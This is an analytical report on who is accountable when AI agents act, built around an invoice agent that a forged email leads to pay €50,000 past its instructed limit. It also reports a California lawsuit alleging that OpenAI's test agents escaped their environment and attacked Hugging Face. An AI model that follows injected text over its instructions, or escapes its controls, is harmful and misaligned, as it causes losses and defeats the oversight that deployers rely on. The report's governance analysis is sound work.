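# Showing who is accountable for what AI agents do: procedures and limits built into the system

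## What it means to account for an agent's action

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often many in a row, towards a goal someone set. NIST, the US standards agency, mentions agents that work for hours on their own, write and debug code, manage email and calendars, and shop. Companies also let agents pay suppliers and change database records, often without anyone checking each step. Accounting for one of these actions means explaining it to someone entitled to ask and bearing the consequences. This was already difficult with ordinary software. It is harder with agents because an agent can send a wrong payment before anyone checks it, whereas a person decides whether to act on a chatbot's wrong answer.

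### How a goal becomes a payment

An agent has two main parts. One is the model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The other is the software around it, which NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) calls scaffolding. Scaffolding gives the model tools, which are functions in ordinary programs that search a database, send an email or move money. The NIST document covers only agents that can make "persistent changes" outside their own system, and notes that organisations can run these agents with little or no human oversight.

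A tool call is a single request by an agent to do something outside the model. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, describes the sequence. For example, if the goal is to pay the supplier invoices due today, the software sends the model that goal, the text of an invoice and a list of available tools, with the details each one requires. The model returns a structured request that names a tool and gives the supplier, account number and amount. The model doesn't run the tool itself. Software outside the model reads the request, makes the payment and sends back the result, and the model then either requests another tool or finishes. One instruction from a person can set off many of these rounds. For most tools, the software that acts on the request belongs to whoever built the application, though Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search,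 on its own servers.

So software sits between the request and the payment, and whoever wrote it decided what it would carry out and what it would refuse. Outsiders can also influence the agent, because the model receives both the company's instructions and the contents of incoming emails as text. NIST lists hostile text of this kind among the new risks of putting a model inside an agent.

### A forged email and €50,000

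Suppose a company's agent pays 10,000 supplier invoices a month. Its instructions are to pass any invoice over €5,000 to the finance team instead of paying it. The agent receives a forged email that appears to come from a regular supplier, with an invoice for €50,000 and a new account number. It pays the invoice, and the company loses the money.

This is an old type of fraud, which investigators call business email compromise. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center puts losses from it at $3 billion in 2025, second only to investment fraud. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) describes a campaign that Microsoft's researchers spotted that August. More than a million emails impersonated senior executives and told accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000. To look convincing, they included an invented thread in which the chief executive forwarded invoices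 from ServiceNow, a real software company. The senders were targeting people, but an agent working through the same inbox would receive the emails too.

Several people and companies had a part in the €50,000 payment, and each will have something reasonable to say about it.

The finance manager will say that nobody could have checked every invoice. At one minute each, 10,000 invoices take about 167 hours, roughly a month of one person's working time, and the company bought the agent to save that time. The engineer who configured the agent will say that the instructions included the €5,000 limit and the agent did not follow it. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, lists what someone in the engineer's role contributes (the prompt, the tools and the guardrails). It also lists the records through which others can hold that person answerable, including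 the reasons for design choices. An auditor will want to know why the agent was connected to a payment tool with no upper limit.

The company is the deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work and gives it access to systems. It will say that it was the victim of a crime and that it relied on a product its supplier had recommended for the job. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a study of governance practitioners, reports both sides of the argument that usually follows. Regulators want the deployer to be responsible, not the model's vendor, while practitioners point out that deployers find it hard to have a human watch every agent and every decision.

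The deployer relies on two developers. The agent vendor, which made the agent software, will say that the customer chose the permissions. The model developer, which trained the language model inside, will say that its model only produced text. Anthropic's guide describes its own models that way, and *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the same fact to argue about blame. It argues that the agent software is downstream of the model and so determines whether and how to act on the model's output, however inappropriate that output is. But the paper also treats the agent as a proxy for the intent of its author or designer, so its argument moves the question of blame from the model developer to the agent vendor without resolving it.

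All of these statements can be true at once.

### Causing, being responsible, being accountable, being liable

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that writers frequently confuse responsibility with liability. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, distinguishes causation, moral responsibility, accountability and liability. A thing, even a faulty component, causes an outcome if it helps bring it about. Moral responsibility also requires the ability to have acted otherwise and some fault in not having done so. Accountability is a duty to explain an action to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a harm or pay a penalty.

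Kroll's example is the first Ariane 5 rocket. Thirty-seven seconds after launch on 4 June 1996, a software routine crashed when it tried to store a number in a format too small to hold it. The rocket veered off course, began to break up and destroyed itself, at a direct cost of about $370 million. The routine that caused the failure served only to keep the rocket balanced on the ground, but the engineers had left it running after lift-off in case of a short delay to the launch. Responsibility was divided among programmers, designers, requirements engineers, testers and project managers, many of whom could have caught the error, and nobody held any one person or team directly responsible. The European Space Agency was clearly liable. It bore the loss and would have owed compensation if the debris had hurt anyone. Kroll does not consider the lack of a single culprit a failure in itself, because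 the agency could blame the development organisation as a whole, and engineering practice changed as a result.

With the invoice, too, the company could absorb the €50,000 and settle the matter financially without anyone ever explaining why the agent was able to send it.

Most writers on AI take their definition of accountability from public administration. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an audit office, a parliament or a superior. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because it separates being held to account from merely supplying information. He also denies that transparency is enough, because publishing something does not oblige any particular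 body to examine it. A company that sends its auditor a complete log of an agent's actions is being transparent, and it is also accountable if the auditor can question somebody about the log and the answers may have consequences.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) apply Bovens's definition of accountability in *No One to Blame* and conclude that an AI agent cannot itself be held accountable. Nobody can sue or imprison an AI system, and it cannot feel remorse. Some legal scholars have proposed making AI systems directly liable, but Nguyen and colleagues reply that neither better engineering nor regulation will give these systems the capacities that accountability requires. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues in legal terms that an agent cannot owe a duty, so the duty has to pass to someone who can.

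Calling an AI agent "autonomous" makes it easy to forget that people enable its actions. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) notes that engineers use the word for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers after Kant use it for a being that can give itself moral law. No current AI system is autonomous in Kant's sense. "The agent decided to pay" may fairly describe the software, but a person gave that software access to the bank account.

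### An instruction and a refusal

Procedural and structural controls can both limit what an agent pays. A procedural control, such as a policy, instruction, review or approval, works only if a person or an agent follows it. For example, the agent's instructions might tell it not to pay more than €5,000. A structural control is a limit built into the system, such as a payment system that rejects any request above €5,000, and it holds whether or not the agent or its operator tries to comply. A deceptive email might persuade the agent to request a larger payment, but the payment system would still reject it, provided the agent cannot change the limit.

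Many arrangements combine procedures with limits built into the system. For example, a payment system may hold any large sum until a manager approves it. The agent cannot skip this hold because it is built into the system, but the manager is only following a procedure when reading the invoice and could approve the payment without doing so.

A structural control can also enforce a bad policy. McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, argues strongly for controlling agents' actions this way (his company sells such a system), but he concedes that the method guarantees only that a system enforces its policy. A flat €5,000 limit, for example, would block a genuine invoice for €50,000 and let through ten forged invoices for €5,000 each.

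### The worry before there were agents

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described how accountability was eroding as institutions handed consequential work to computers. She identified four barriers to accountability, the first of which is that many people have a hand in any one system. Kroll credits her with separating accountability from liability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited her argument for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022).

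In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) examine technical ways to make automated decisions accountable. They argue that the oversight methods courts and legislators developed for human decision-makers often fail on software. For example, it is unclear how to judge a program's intent. Legal scholars mostly wanted transparency, and publishing the source code was the obvious way to provide it. Kroll and colleagues consider this neither necessary nor sufficient. Even experts struggle to predict what a program will do by reading its code, and when a system has derived its rule from data, the code reveals only the learning method. Publication can also expose private information or help tax cheats avoid being selected for audits. Nor does publishing a rule show that it was followed, so a traveller whom airport security pulls aside can still wonder whether the officers used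 the rule or singled them out on a whim.

The article proposes building the evidence in from the start instead, because engineers have far more powerful tools while designing a system than after it is built. They can design a system to prove to an outsider that it made its decisions under an announced set of rules and applied them consistently in each case, a condition the article calls procedural regularity. One method is a cryptographic commitment. The authority publishes a string of characters that fixes its rule in advance without revealing it, and an overseer can later check the rule against the string. The article shows how the US State Department's diversity visa lottery could be redesigned in this way.

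A short version of the work, *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), recommends that policymakers think in terms of invariants, which are facts about a system that are true whatever the input. An invariant is similar to a structural control. For example, "No payment above €5,000 leaves this system" is an invariant if the payment system enforces it, but only an expectation if it appears just in the agent's instructions.

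In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) objected that the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes rather than in the code, so no constraint on the decision process can guarantee a fair result. Kroll and colleagues had already conceded part of this. Procedural regularity establishes that a system followed its rules, but not that the rules are good, and much the same is true of McCann's enforced policies.

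Their examples were mostly systems that repeatedly decide one kind of case, such as a visa or loan application. An agent chooses its own sequence of steps, and those steps have effects. McCann describes the change as a move from asking whether a program computed correctly to asking whether it should have done what it did.

### What the €50,000 payment leaves open

An auditor, regulator or court will first ask who is accountable for the payment. Each party can blame another, and one may be liable while another has to provide the explanation.

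*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent sends an email on someone's behalf and the recipient reports the next day that it disclosed information it should not have. The questions are what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Auditability, as the paper uses the term, means that the system leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to answer them. For the invoice, that evidence would include the email as the agent received it, the instructions in force that day, the request the model produced and the payment system's response, along with some reason to believe that nobody has edited any of it since.

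For this one payment, a limit that holds whatever anyone does looks like the obvious choice over a rule that someone has to follow. The choice is less obvious for a genuine €50,000 invoice due the same afternoon, or for the agent's emails to suppliers, where nobody can list in advance every sentence the agent must not send.

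## Deciding who answers for an agent

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that nobody can fairly be blamed for what a system like an AI agent does. Its examples were self-adjusting elevators and Sony's robot dog. A company has to address this argument before it names someone to answer for its agent. If Matthias is right, the company would only be choosing someone to punish, and that person could not fairly be blamed.

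### Whether anyone deserves the blame

Matthias observes that the manual for an ordinary machine settles who is responsible for what the machine does. The manual describes how the machine will behave, and an operator who uses it that way takes on responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Responsibility falls on whoever had control, so someone who burns down a house with a candle in ordinary use is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

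His argument about machines that learn has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. Nobody has that knowledge and control over a particular act of a machine that learns.
3. So nobody deserves blame for that act.

Most of the paper defends the claim about knowledge and control. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect it to find a mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so its makers can only run test cases and observe the results. If the network keeps learning in use, even those results go out of date. It also learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable however good the engineering. Matthias imagines an elevator that has adapted to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting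 on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this.

Matthias thinks a human checker doesn't solve the problem either. He gives the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist, and points out that if every such machine had an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine. The same argument could apply to the finance manager with 10,000 invoices a month.

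The usual reply is that people chose to deploy the system and decided what it could do. This is a strong reply to the premise about knowledge, because people often deserve blame for harms they could not have described in advance. A haulage firm that sends out a lorry it knows has worn brakes can be blamed for a crash without knowing where it would happen or who would be in the other car. Matthias rejects a statistical version of this point. He writes that knowing that 97% of elevators run close to their best performance is no guarantee against an error and so doesn't help to settle responsibility. That is true of the single stranded executive, but whoever connects an agent to a bank account is accepting a rate of error, so the rate is the right thing to know when making that decision. In a footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such elevators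 without proper warnings. He calls this a different point, but it is the main one for a company deciding whether to deploy an agent.

The claim that nobody has control needs more care, because today's agents differ from the machines Matthias had in mind. The language model inside an agent usually doesn't keep learning while it pays invoices, because its developer fixes its internal numbers before release and changes them only with a new version. But the model also responds to text that nobody at the company wrote, so a forged email can change what it does. Matthias is therefore right that the engineer could not have predicted this particular payment. The engineer could still have limited which requests the payment system would carry out. The company could have capped each payment at €5,000 in that system, but did not. Nobody has to understand the model to know that such a cap would block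 a €50,000 payment.

His claim that society cannot do without such machines is persuasive for planetary exploration, or for a village with no pathologist. But the company in the invoice example could have gone on paying its suppliers by hand. Accepting some unsupervised errors to save about 167 hours of work a month may well have been sensible, but the company chose to do it.

These replies leave part of the gap open. If the company had capped payments and tested the agent against forged emails, and the agent had then caused a loss in a way nobody in the field had described, it would be unfair to blame anyone. Matthias compares such cases to a technician on Earth who steers a Mars vehicle, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society absorbs the cost, for example through taxes and insurance. I think few losses from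 office agents are likely to be of this kind, because most depend on a permission that somebody granted.

Even when nobody is to blame for what an agent did, people can still have other duties. Matthias says he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together, which makes his conclusion look broader than it is. The law often makes people pay for harm that was not their fault, and a company can owe an explanation for an accident that nobody could have prevented.

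### Many hands, and the nearest employee

Nissenbaum's barrier of "many hands" is a different problem, in which many people had some control but none had all of it. The phrase comes from political philosophy, where Dennis Thompson had used it to describe public officials. Nissenbaum explained in 1996 that, in a large organisation, the person whose act directly causes a harm is often not the person who made the decisions behind it. Anyone looking for a single culprit who did both will not find one, and may conclude that nobody is accountable.

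In the invoice example, one person chose the product, another wrote the instructions, and someone else connected the payment tool. Each could reasonably assume that a colleague had thought about the maximum payment. Nissenbaum also described a habit of blaming the computer, which ends the inquiry before it reaches any of these people. Saying "the agent decided to pay" has the same effect that "it was a computer error" had in the 1990s.

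Organisations that name a culprit often choose the employee closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

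A death in Tempe, Arizona, shows why responsibility for an automated system's actions is rarely clear-cut. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. US accident investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber's assessment of safety risks and its supervision of its drivers. The company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one and disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Some of the blame was fair because she could have braked, but she had no control over how many people Uber put in the car.

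Experiments suggest that the public shares this tendency when a human and a machine both make mistakes. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people to judge imaginary crashes in cars that a human and a machine drove together. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine, but they blamed the machine less when both made mistakes. A human and a machine also both make mistakes when an agent requests a bad payment and an employee fails to catch it, although judgements about imaginary car crashes may not carry over to an accounts department.

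The company could easily build a crumple zone into its invoice process by asking an accounts clerk to approve each day's payments. The tool makes about 480 payments per working day, so checking them at a minute each would take eight hours. A clerk with other work to do will soon press "approve all". When the €50,000 goes missing, there will be a record that the clerk approved the payment, but no record of who decided to run the payment tool without a cap.

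### What a named owner needs

A company can avoid both problems by naming one owner for each agent before it starts work, but this only helps if the owner is in a position to answer for what the agent does. Matthias's conditions for blame and Elish's warning about operators imply that the owner should know what the agent can do and have the power to stop it and change its limits.

The owner needs only modest knowledge of the agent: which systems it can reach, the largest payment it can make, how often it gets things wrong and who is likely to try to deceive it. The owner can know all this even though nobody can predict each of the agent's requests. The owner of the invoice agent should have known that the €5,000 limit was only an instruction.

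The owner must be able to stop the agent as quickly as it acts and at any hour it runs. If it pays invoices at three in the morning, an owner who must first open a support ticket with the vendor cannot stop it in time. Someone else must be able to stop it while the owner is on holiday.

Of the powers an owner needs, companies most easily forget the power to change the agent's limits. An owner who can only switch the agent off has to choose between letting every payment through and paying no suppliers at all, and after a near miss, most would leave it running. An owner who can also lower the payment cap or remove a tool can respond in proportion to the problem.

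The accounts clerk fails this test because a clerk cannot set a cap. The engineer may be technically able to do everything but lack the authority to suspend payments to suppliers. The chief executive has the authority but probably couldn't list the agent's tools. The finance manager is therefore the natural owner, provided the company supplies regular reports on the agent's errors and an engineer who will make changes when asked.

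Documents alone don't show that an owner passes. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. It asks instead for evidence of a named reviewer, the decisions that person may take, what triggers an intervention, how problems are escalated, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. An auditor could also ask the owner to stop the agent or halve its payment limit while the auditor watches. This would show whether the owner can do it without asking colleagues how.

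Passing the test gives the owner a duty to explain, but it doesn't mean the owner is to blame for everything the agent does. It also doesn't determine who pays, since legal liability falls mainly on companies.

### When an agent commits the company

Businesses have acted through other people for centuries, and agency law decides when those people's actions bind the business. The principal is the person or organisation that someone acts for. A human agent has actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal has told them to do. Apparent authority exists when something the principal said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has permission.

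The difference matters when the principal gives a private instruction. Suppose a company has let its purchasing officer place €20,000 orders with the same supplier for years, then privately tells her not to order anything above €5,000. If she places another €20,000 order, she has no actual authority for it. But the supplier doesn't know about the new limit, so it can probably still hold the company to the order.

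An AI agent only partly fits this scheme. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even when it malfunctions in unexpected ways. Actual authority is hard to apply to software because it depends on what the agent reasonably believes. Apparent authority is easier to apply because it depends on what the principal has shown to outsiders. A limit in an agent's prompt resembles the private instruction to the purchasing officer. If the company lets its agent negotiate with suppliers by email, and the agent accepts an offer above the limit, the supplier has a good argument that the company must honour it. The argument is much weaker if the supplier had reason to suspect a mistake.

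The US E-SIGN Act of 2000, which gave electronic signatures and contracts legal effect across the country, also covers "electronic agents". It defines them as programs or other automated means that start an action or respond to electronic records without a person reviewing it at the time. This definition fits an AI agent well. Under the Act, nobody can avoid a contract solely because an electronic agent took part in making it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not set out when an action is attributable to someone, so a court must look to other law to decide who is bound.

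A court may judge a program's "state of mind" by what its programmer knew, as Singapore's Court of Appeal did in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on an exchange, a trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. The exchange argued that the trades were a mistake and that the seller must have known it. The court considered what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades, and ruled against the exchange. It relied on the program being deterministic, meaning that the same input always gave the same output. Programmers of today's agents know far less about what their software will do in a given case, so the ruling is an uncertain guide for agents.

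*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) held an airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice. Jake Moffatt wanted to fly after his grandmother's death, and the chatbot told him that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. It also linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused to pay. It argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him, which the tribunal took as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this, finding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

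*Moffatt* does not make companies liable for everything their AI systems produce, though people sometimes cite it that way. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so a company that had taken such care would have had a defence. Decisions of this small-claims tribunal also don't bind other courts. The case does show that one of the first decision-makers to hear a company blame its chatbot rejected the argument.

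### A user's password and a website's refusal

Agents also act inside other companies' systems, often with a user's password. Courts are now considering whether the user's permission is enough to allow this. The question would arise if the company's invoice agent signed in to a supplier's online portal to download bills and the supplier's terms allowed only human users.

The leading US precedent predates AI agents. Power Ventures ran a service that gathered a person's social media accounts in one place, and it accessed Facebook with its users' consent. Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it, but Power Ventures carried on. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that by carrying on, the company broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, because the users' permission could not override Facebook's refusal. The court reasoned that a bank could likewise ban a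 man who turned up with a shotgun, even if he had a friend's permission to fetch jewellery from the friend's safe deposit box.

Amazon relied on the same law when it sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Perplexity argues that an assistant working for a user has the user's permissions. Amazon argues that an outside company's software also needs Amazon's permission and should identify itself. A federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but an appeals court then put it on hold.

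Perplexity's view has some merit. People already use software to read web pages aloud or fill in forms, and nobody thinks a website should approve each program. But a website owner can't easily tell a careful assistant from a reckless one, and bears part of the cost when thousands of agents arrive at once. Until the courts settle the matter, a company has good reason to check that both the user and the website have given permission. A delegation token, a signed statement of what someone has allowed an agent to do, can prove the user's consent but not the website's.

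### The defence that California removed

Someone who blames an AI system for a loss may sue the company that used it, the company that made it, or both. Since the start of 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has barred any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system from arguing in a California court "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

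A letter of support from the University of San Diego (2025) calls the bill "operatively a single sentence". It describes the bill as clarifying what even opponents accept should be the law, and warns that the excuse would otherwise leave injured people with no recourse. Californians already had a general duty to use ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis explains. The new law keeps that duty unchanged and removes one way of avoiding it.

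AB 316 leaves other defences open, and a plaintiff still has to win the underlying case. The law expressly lets a defendant bring evidence about causation, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of other people or companies. The law firm Baker Botts describes the law's prohibition as "narrow but targeted".

The law accepts part of Matthias's argument. A defendant can no longer argue that no human is responsible because the machine acted autonomously, but can still use Matthias's premise about foresight to argue that no reasonable company would have expected the behaviour. Courts will have to separate these two defences, and I expect the same expert witnesses to testify for both.

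If the company in the invoice example sued its agent vendor in California, the vendor could not defend itself by saying that the payment was the agent's own act. It could still argue that the company had left the payment tool without a cap and that a criminal caused the loss.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Foreseeability is central to the most prominent lawsuit so far over the actions of AI agents. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. In July, hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's experimental models had escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over about two and a half days. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous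 but chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

The state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards. It also claims that the company's conduct amounts to a public nuisance, a legal term for interference with rights that a whole community shares. AB 316 only takes away a defence, so neither claim is based on it, but it could become relevant if OpenAI argued that its agents had acted alone.

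Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists what the state wants from the court:

- orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance
- civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC
- restitution of money or property that the company improperly obtained
- surrender of any profits from the violations

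The size of the penalties would depend on how the court counts violations. The complaint refers to more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements, or the customers who relied on them. The orders and the surrender of profits may well matter more than the penalties.

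An OpenAI spokesperson said that California's lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company says that it has been transparent, and points to the technical and independent reports it published and to stronger safeguards. It also says that it notified the affected organisations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The point about other labs may not help OpenAI much in court, because it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen a problem if the whole industry knows about it.

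The parties also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Xinhua reports the allegation that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. As of early December 2026, no court has ruled on any of these allegations.

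OpenAI built the models, ran the agents and set up the testing environment, so it has no separate deployer or outside vendor to blame. Most companies with agents have at least one of each, and European law gives deployers and vendors separate duties.

### Logging and oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act assigns duties to providers and deployers before any harm occurs. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the invoice example, the agent vendor would be the provider and the company would be the deployer. A deployer can become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifying it.

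The Act's main duties on logging and human oversight apply to high-risk systems. Providers must build these systems to record events automatically throughout their life and to allow human oversight, including the ability to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. Providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must also keep logs for at least six months and tell providers and authorities about risks and incidents. The current text of the Act, as it appears in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This comes close to the test for a named owner. The Act requires knowledge and the power to stop the system, but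 it doesn't spell out a power to change the system's limits, so a company could comply without letting its overseer change them.

The logging duty requires a deployer to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Many agents run on the vendor's servers, so the deployer may have very little to keep and would have to ask the vendor for the record of its own agent's actions. The deployer can address this in the contract, preferably before it needs the logs.

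None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The duties for stand-alone systems were due on 2 August 2026, the date that much of the guidance still in circulation gives, and those for systems embedded in regulated products were due a year later. An amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley reports, and postponed both. Another firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates:

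| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment, education and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems embedded in products that other EU laws regulate | 2 August 2028 |

The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the others.

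The postponement makes little difference to the invoice agent, because paying suppliers is not among the listed fields. The company could still adopt the logging and oversight rules voluntarily, and probably should, given the sums involved. By contrast, an agent that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness would normally count as high-risk.

### Who answers to whom for the €50,000

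With the law in place, we can fill in most of the invoice example. In the table, we assume that the finance manager is the agent's named owner.

| Who answers | To whom | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Finance manager | Why the €5,000 limit existed only as an instruction |
| Finance manager | Senior management and auditors | What the agent could do, and what happened after the loss |
| Senior management | The board and owners of the company | Deploying the agent, and giving its owner enough power |
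| The company | Its bank and its suppliers | Payments and commitments that the agent made in its name |
| Agent vendor | The company | Defects, and promises about what the product could safely do |
| Model developer | Agent vendor | What it promised about the model |
| The fraudster | The company and the criminal courts | The theft |

The company will struggle to recover the loss from its bank. In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code treats a payment order as authorised if the customer authorised it or agency law binds the customer to it. A company that gave its agent access to the account can hardly claim that the agent had no permission to use it. If the forged invoice copied a genuine bill, the company will usually still owe the real supplier.

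The company's claim against the vendor depends mostly on their contract, and software contracts commonly cap what the vendor must pay. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product but lets only natural persons claim compensation, so it would not help the company. The company may have no contract with the model developer. The fraudster owes the whole sum but is the least likely to be found.

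Inside the company, who should answer for the agent depends largely on whether the finance manager was really its owner or only had the title. If the manager never learned that the payment tool lacked a cap, and only the engineer could have added one, the manager can describe what happened but could not have prevented it. Blaming the manager would repeat what Elish described. In that case, senior management should explain why it put the agent to work without giving anyone the means to control it.

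## Procedures: written rules, reviews and human approval

Checks that many companies already make on staff and software could have shown the finance manager that the payment cap was missing long before the forged email arrived. Two official documents adapt these checks to AI agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) jointly with the US agencies CISA and NSA and their counterparts in Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Both documents are advisory, but the law firm Baker McKenzie takes the joint guidance as a sign that US companies will have to govern, monitor and explain what their agents do.

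### Listing the agents

An inventory prevents a company from running agents that nobody remembers or supervises. IMDA recommends that a central system issue every agent's identity and permissions, and that each identity be traceable to a person, a department or a supervising agent. An inventory entry that lists a supervising agent should also name a person, because an agent cannot be held accountable.

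The entry for the invoice agent would name the finance manager, list the inbox and the payment tool, and state the largest payment the tool allows. Whoever filled in that last field would have had to write "no limit". A dated entry signed by the manager would also be good evidence of what the manager knew.

Inventories fail by falling behind what people do. *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure*, a sponsored article about a roundtable held with Cisco in June 2026, describes how this happens in financial firms. An employee starts using a tool for research, then makes it part of a routine, and eventually relies on it for operational decisions. None of these changes feels big enough to register. Participants also warned that naming a single owner often burdens the person least able to control the outcome.

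The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to compare the register regularly with the agents that are running, and to refuse access to any agent missing from it. An auditor can make a similar comparison by listing every account that reached the payment system last month and looking for each one in the register. An auditor who starts from the register instead will miss any agent that nobody entered.

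### Assessing the risk before release

A risk assessment should stop a company from giving an agent a job where its errors would be unacceptable. IMDA separates the factors that make an error more harmful from those that make one more likely. Harm depends partly on whether the agent can change data or only read it, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Likelihood depends on the agent's freedom to choose its own steps, the complexity of the task and its exposure to outside systems. The invoice agent carries a high risk on both measures because it moves money that is hard to recover and reads emails from strangers.

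The official documents differ on whether organisations should use such an agent. The joint guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which seems to rule out paying suppliers. IMDA's framework allows for agents that make payments, with human approval above a set amount. The stricter advice is safer, but a company can get much of the same protection by assessing each kind of action separately.

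Dayos, a business software company in IMDA's case studies, did this for an agent that handles requests to its IT department. It scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent deals with about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The scores still depend on judgement. Dayos treats password resets as low-risk because they are reversible, but an impostor who obtained one could do a lot of damage before anybody reversed it.

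The evidence from this stage is a dated document that records who accepted which risks. It is worth little if someone wrote it after the decision to deploy, or if it describes the agent the company meant to build rather than the one it built. The assessment of the invoice agent might well have recorded a €5,000 limit because the instructions mentioned one, but an assessor who tried a €6,000 test payment would have found that nothing enforced it.

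### Why an instruction in a prompt is a procedure

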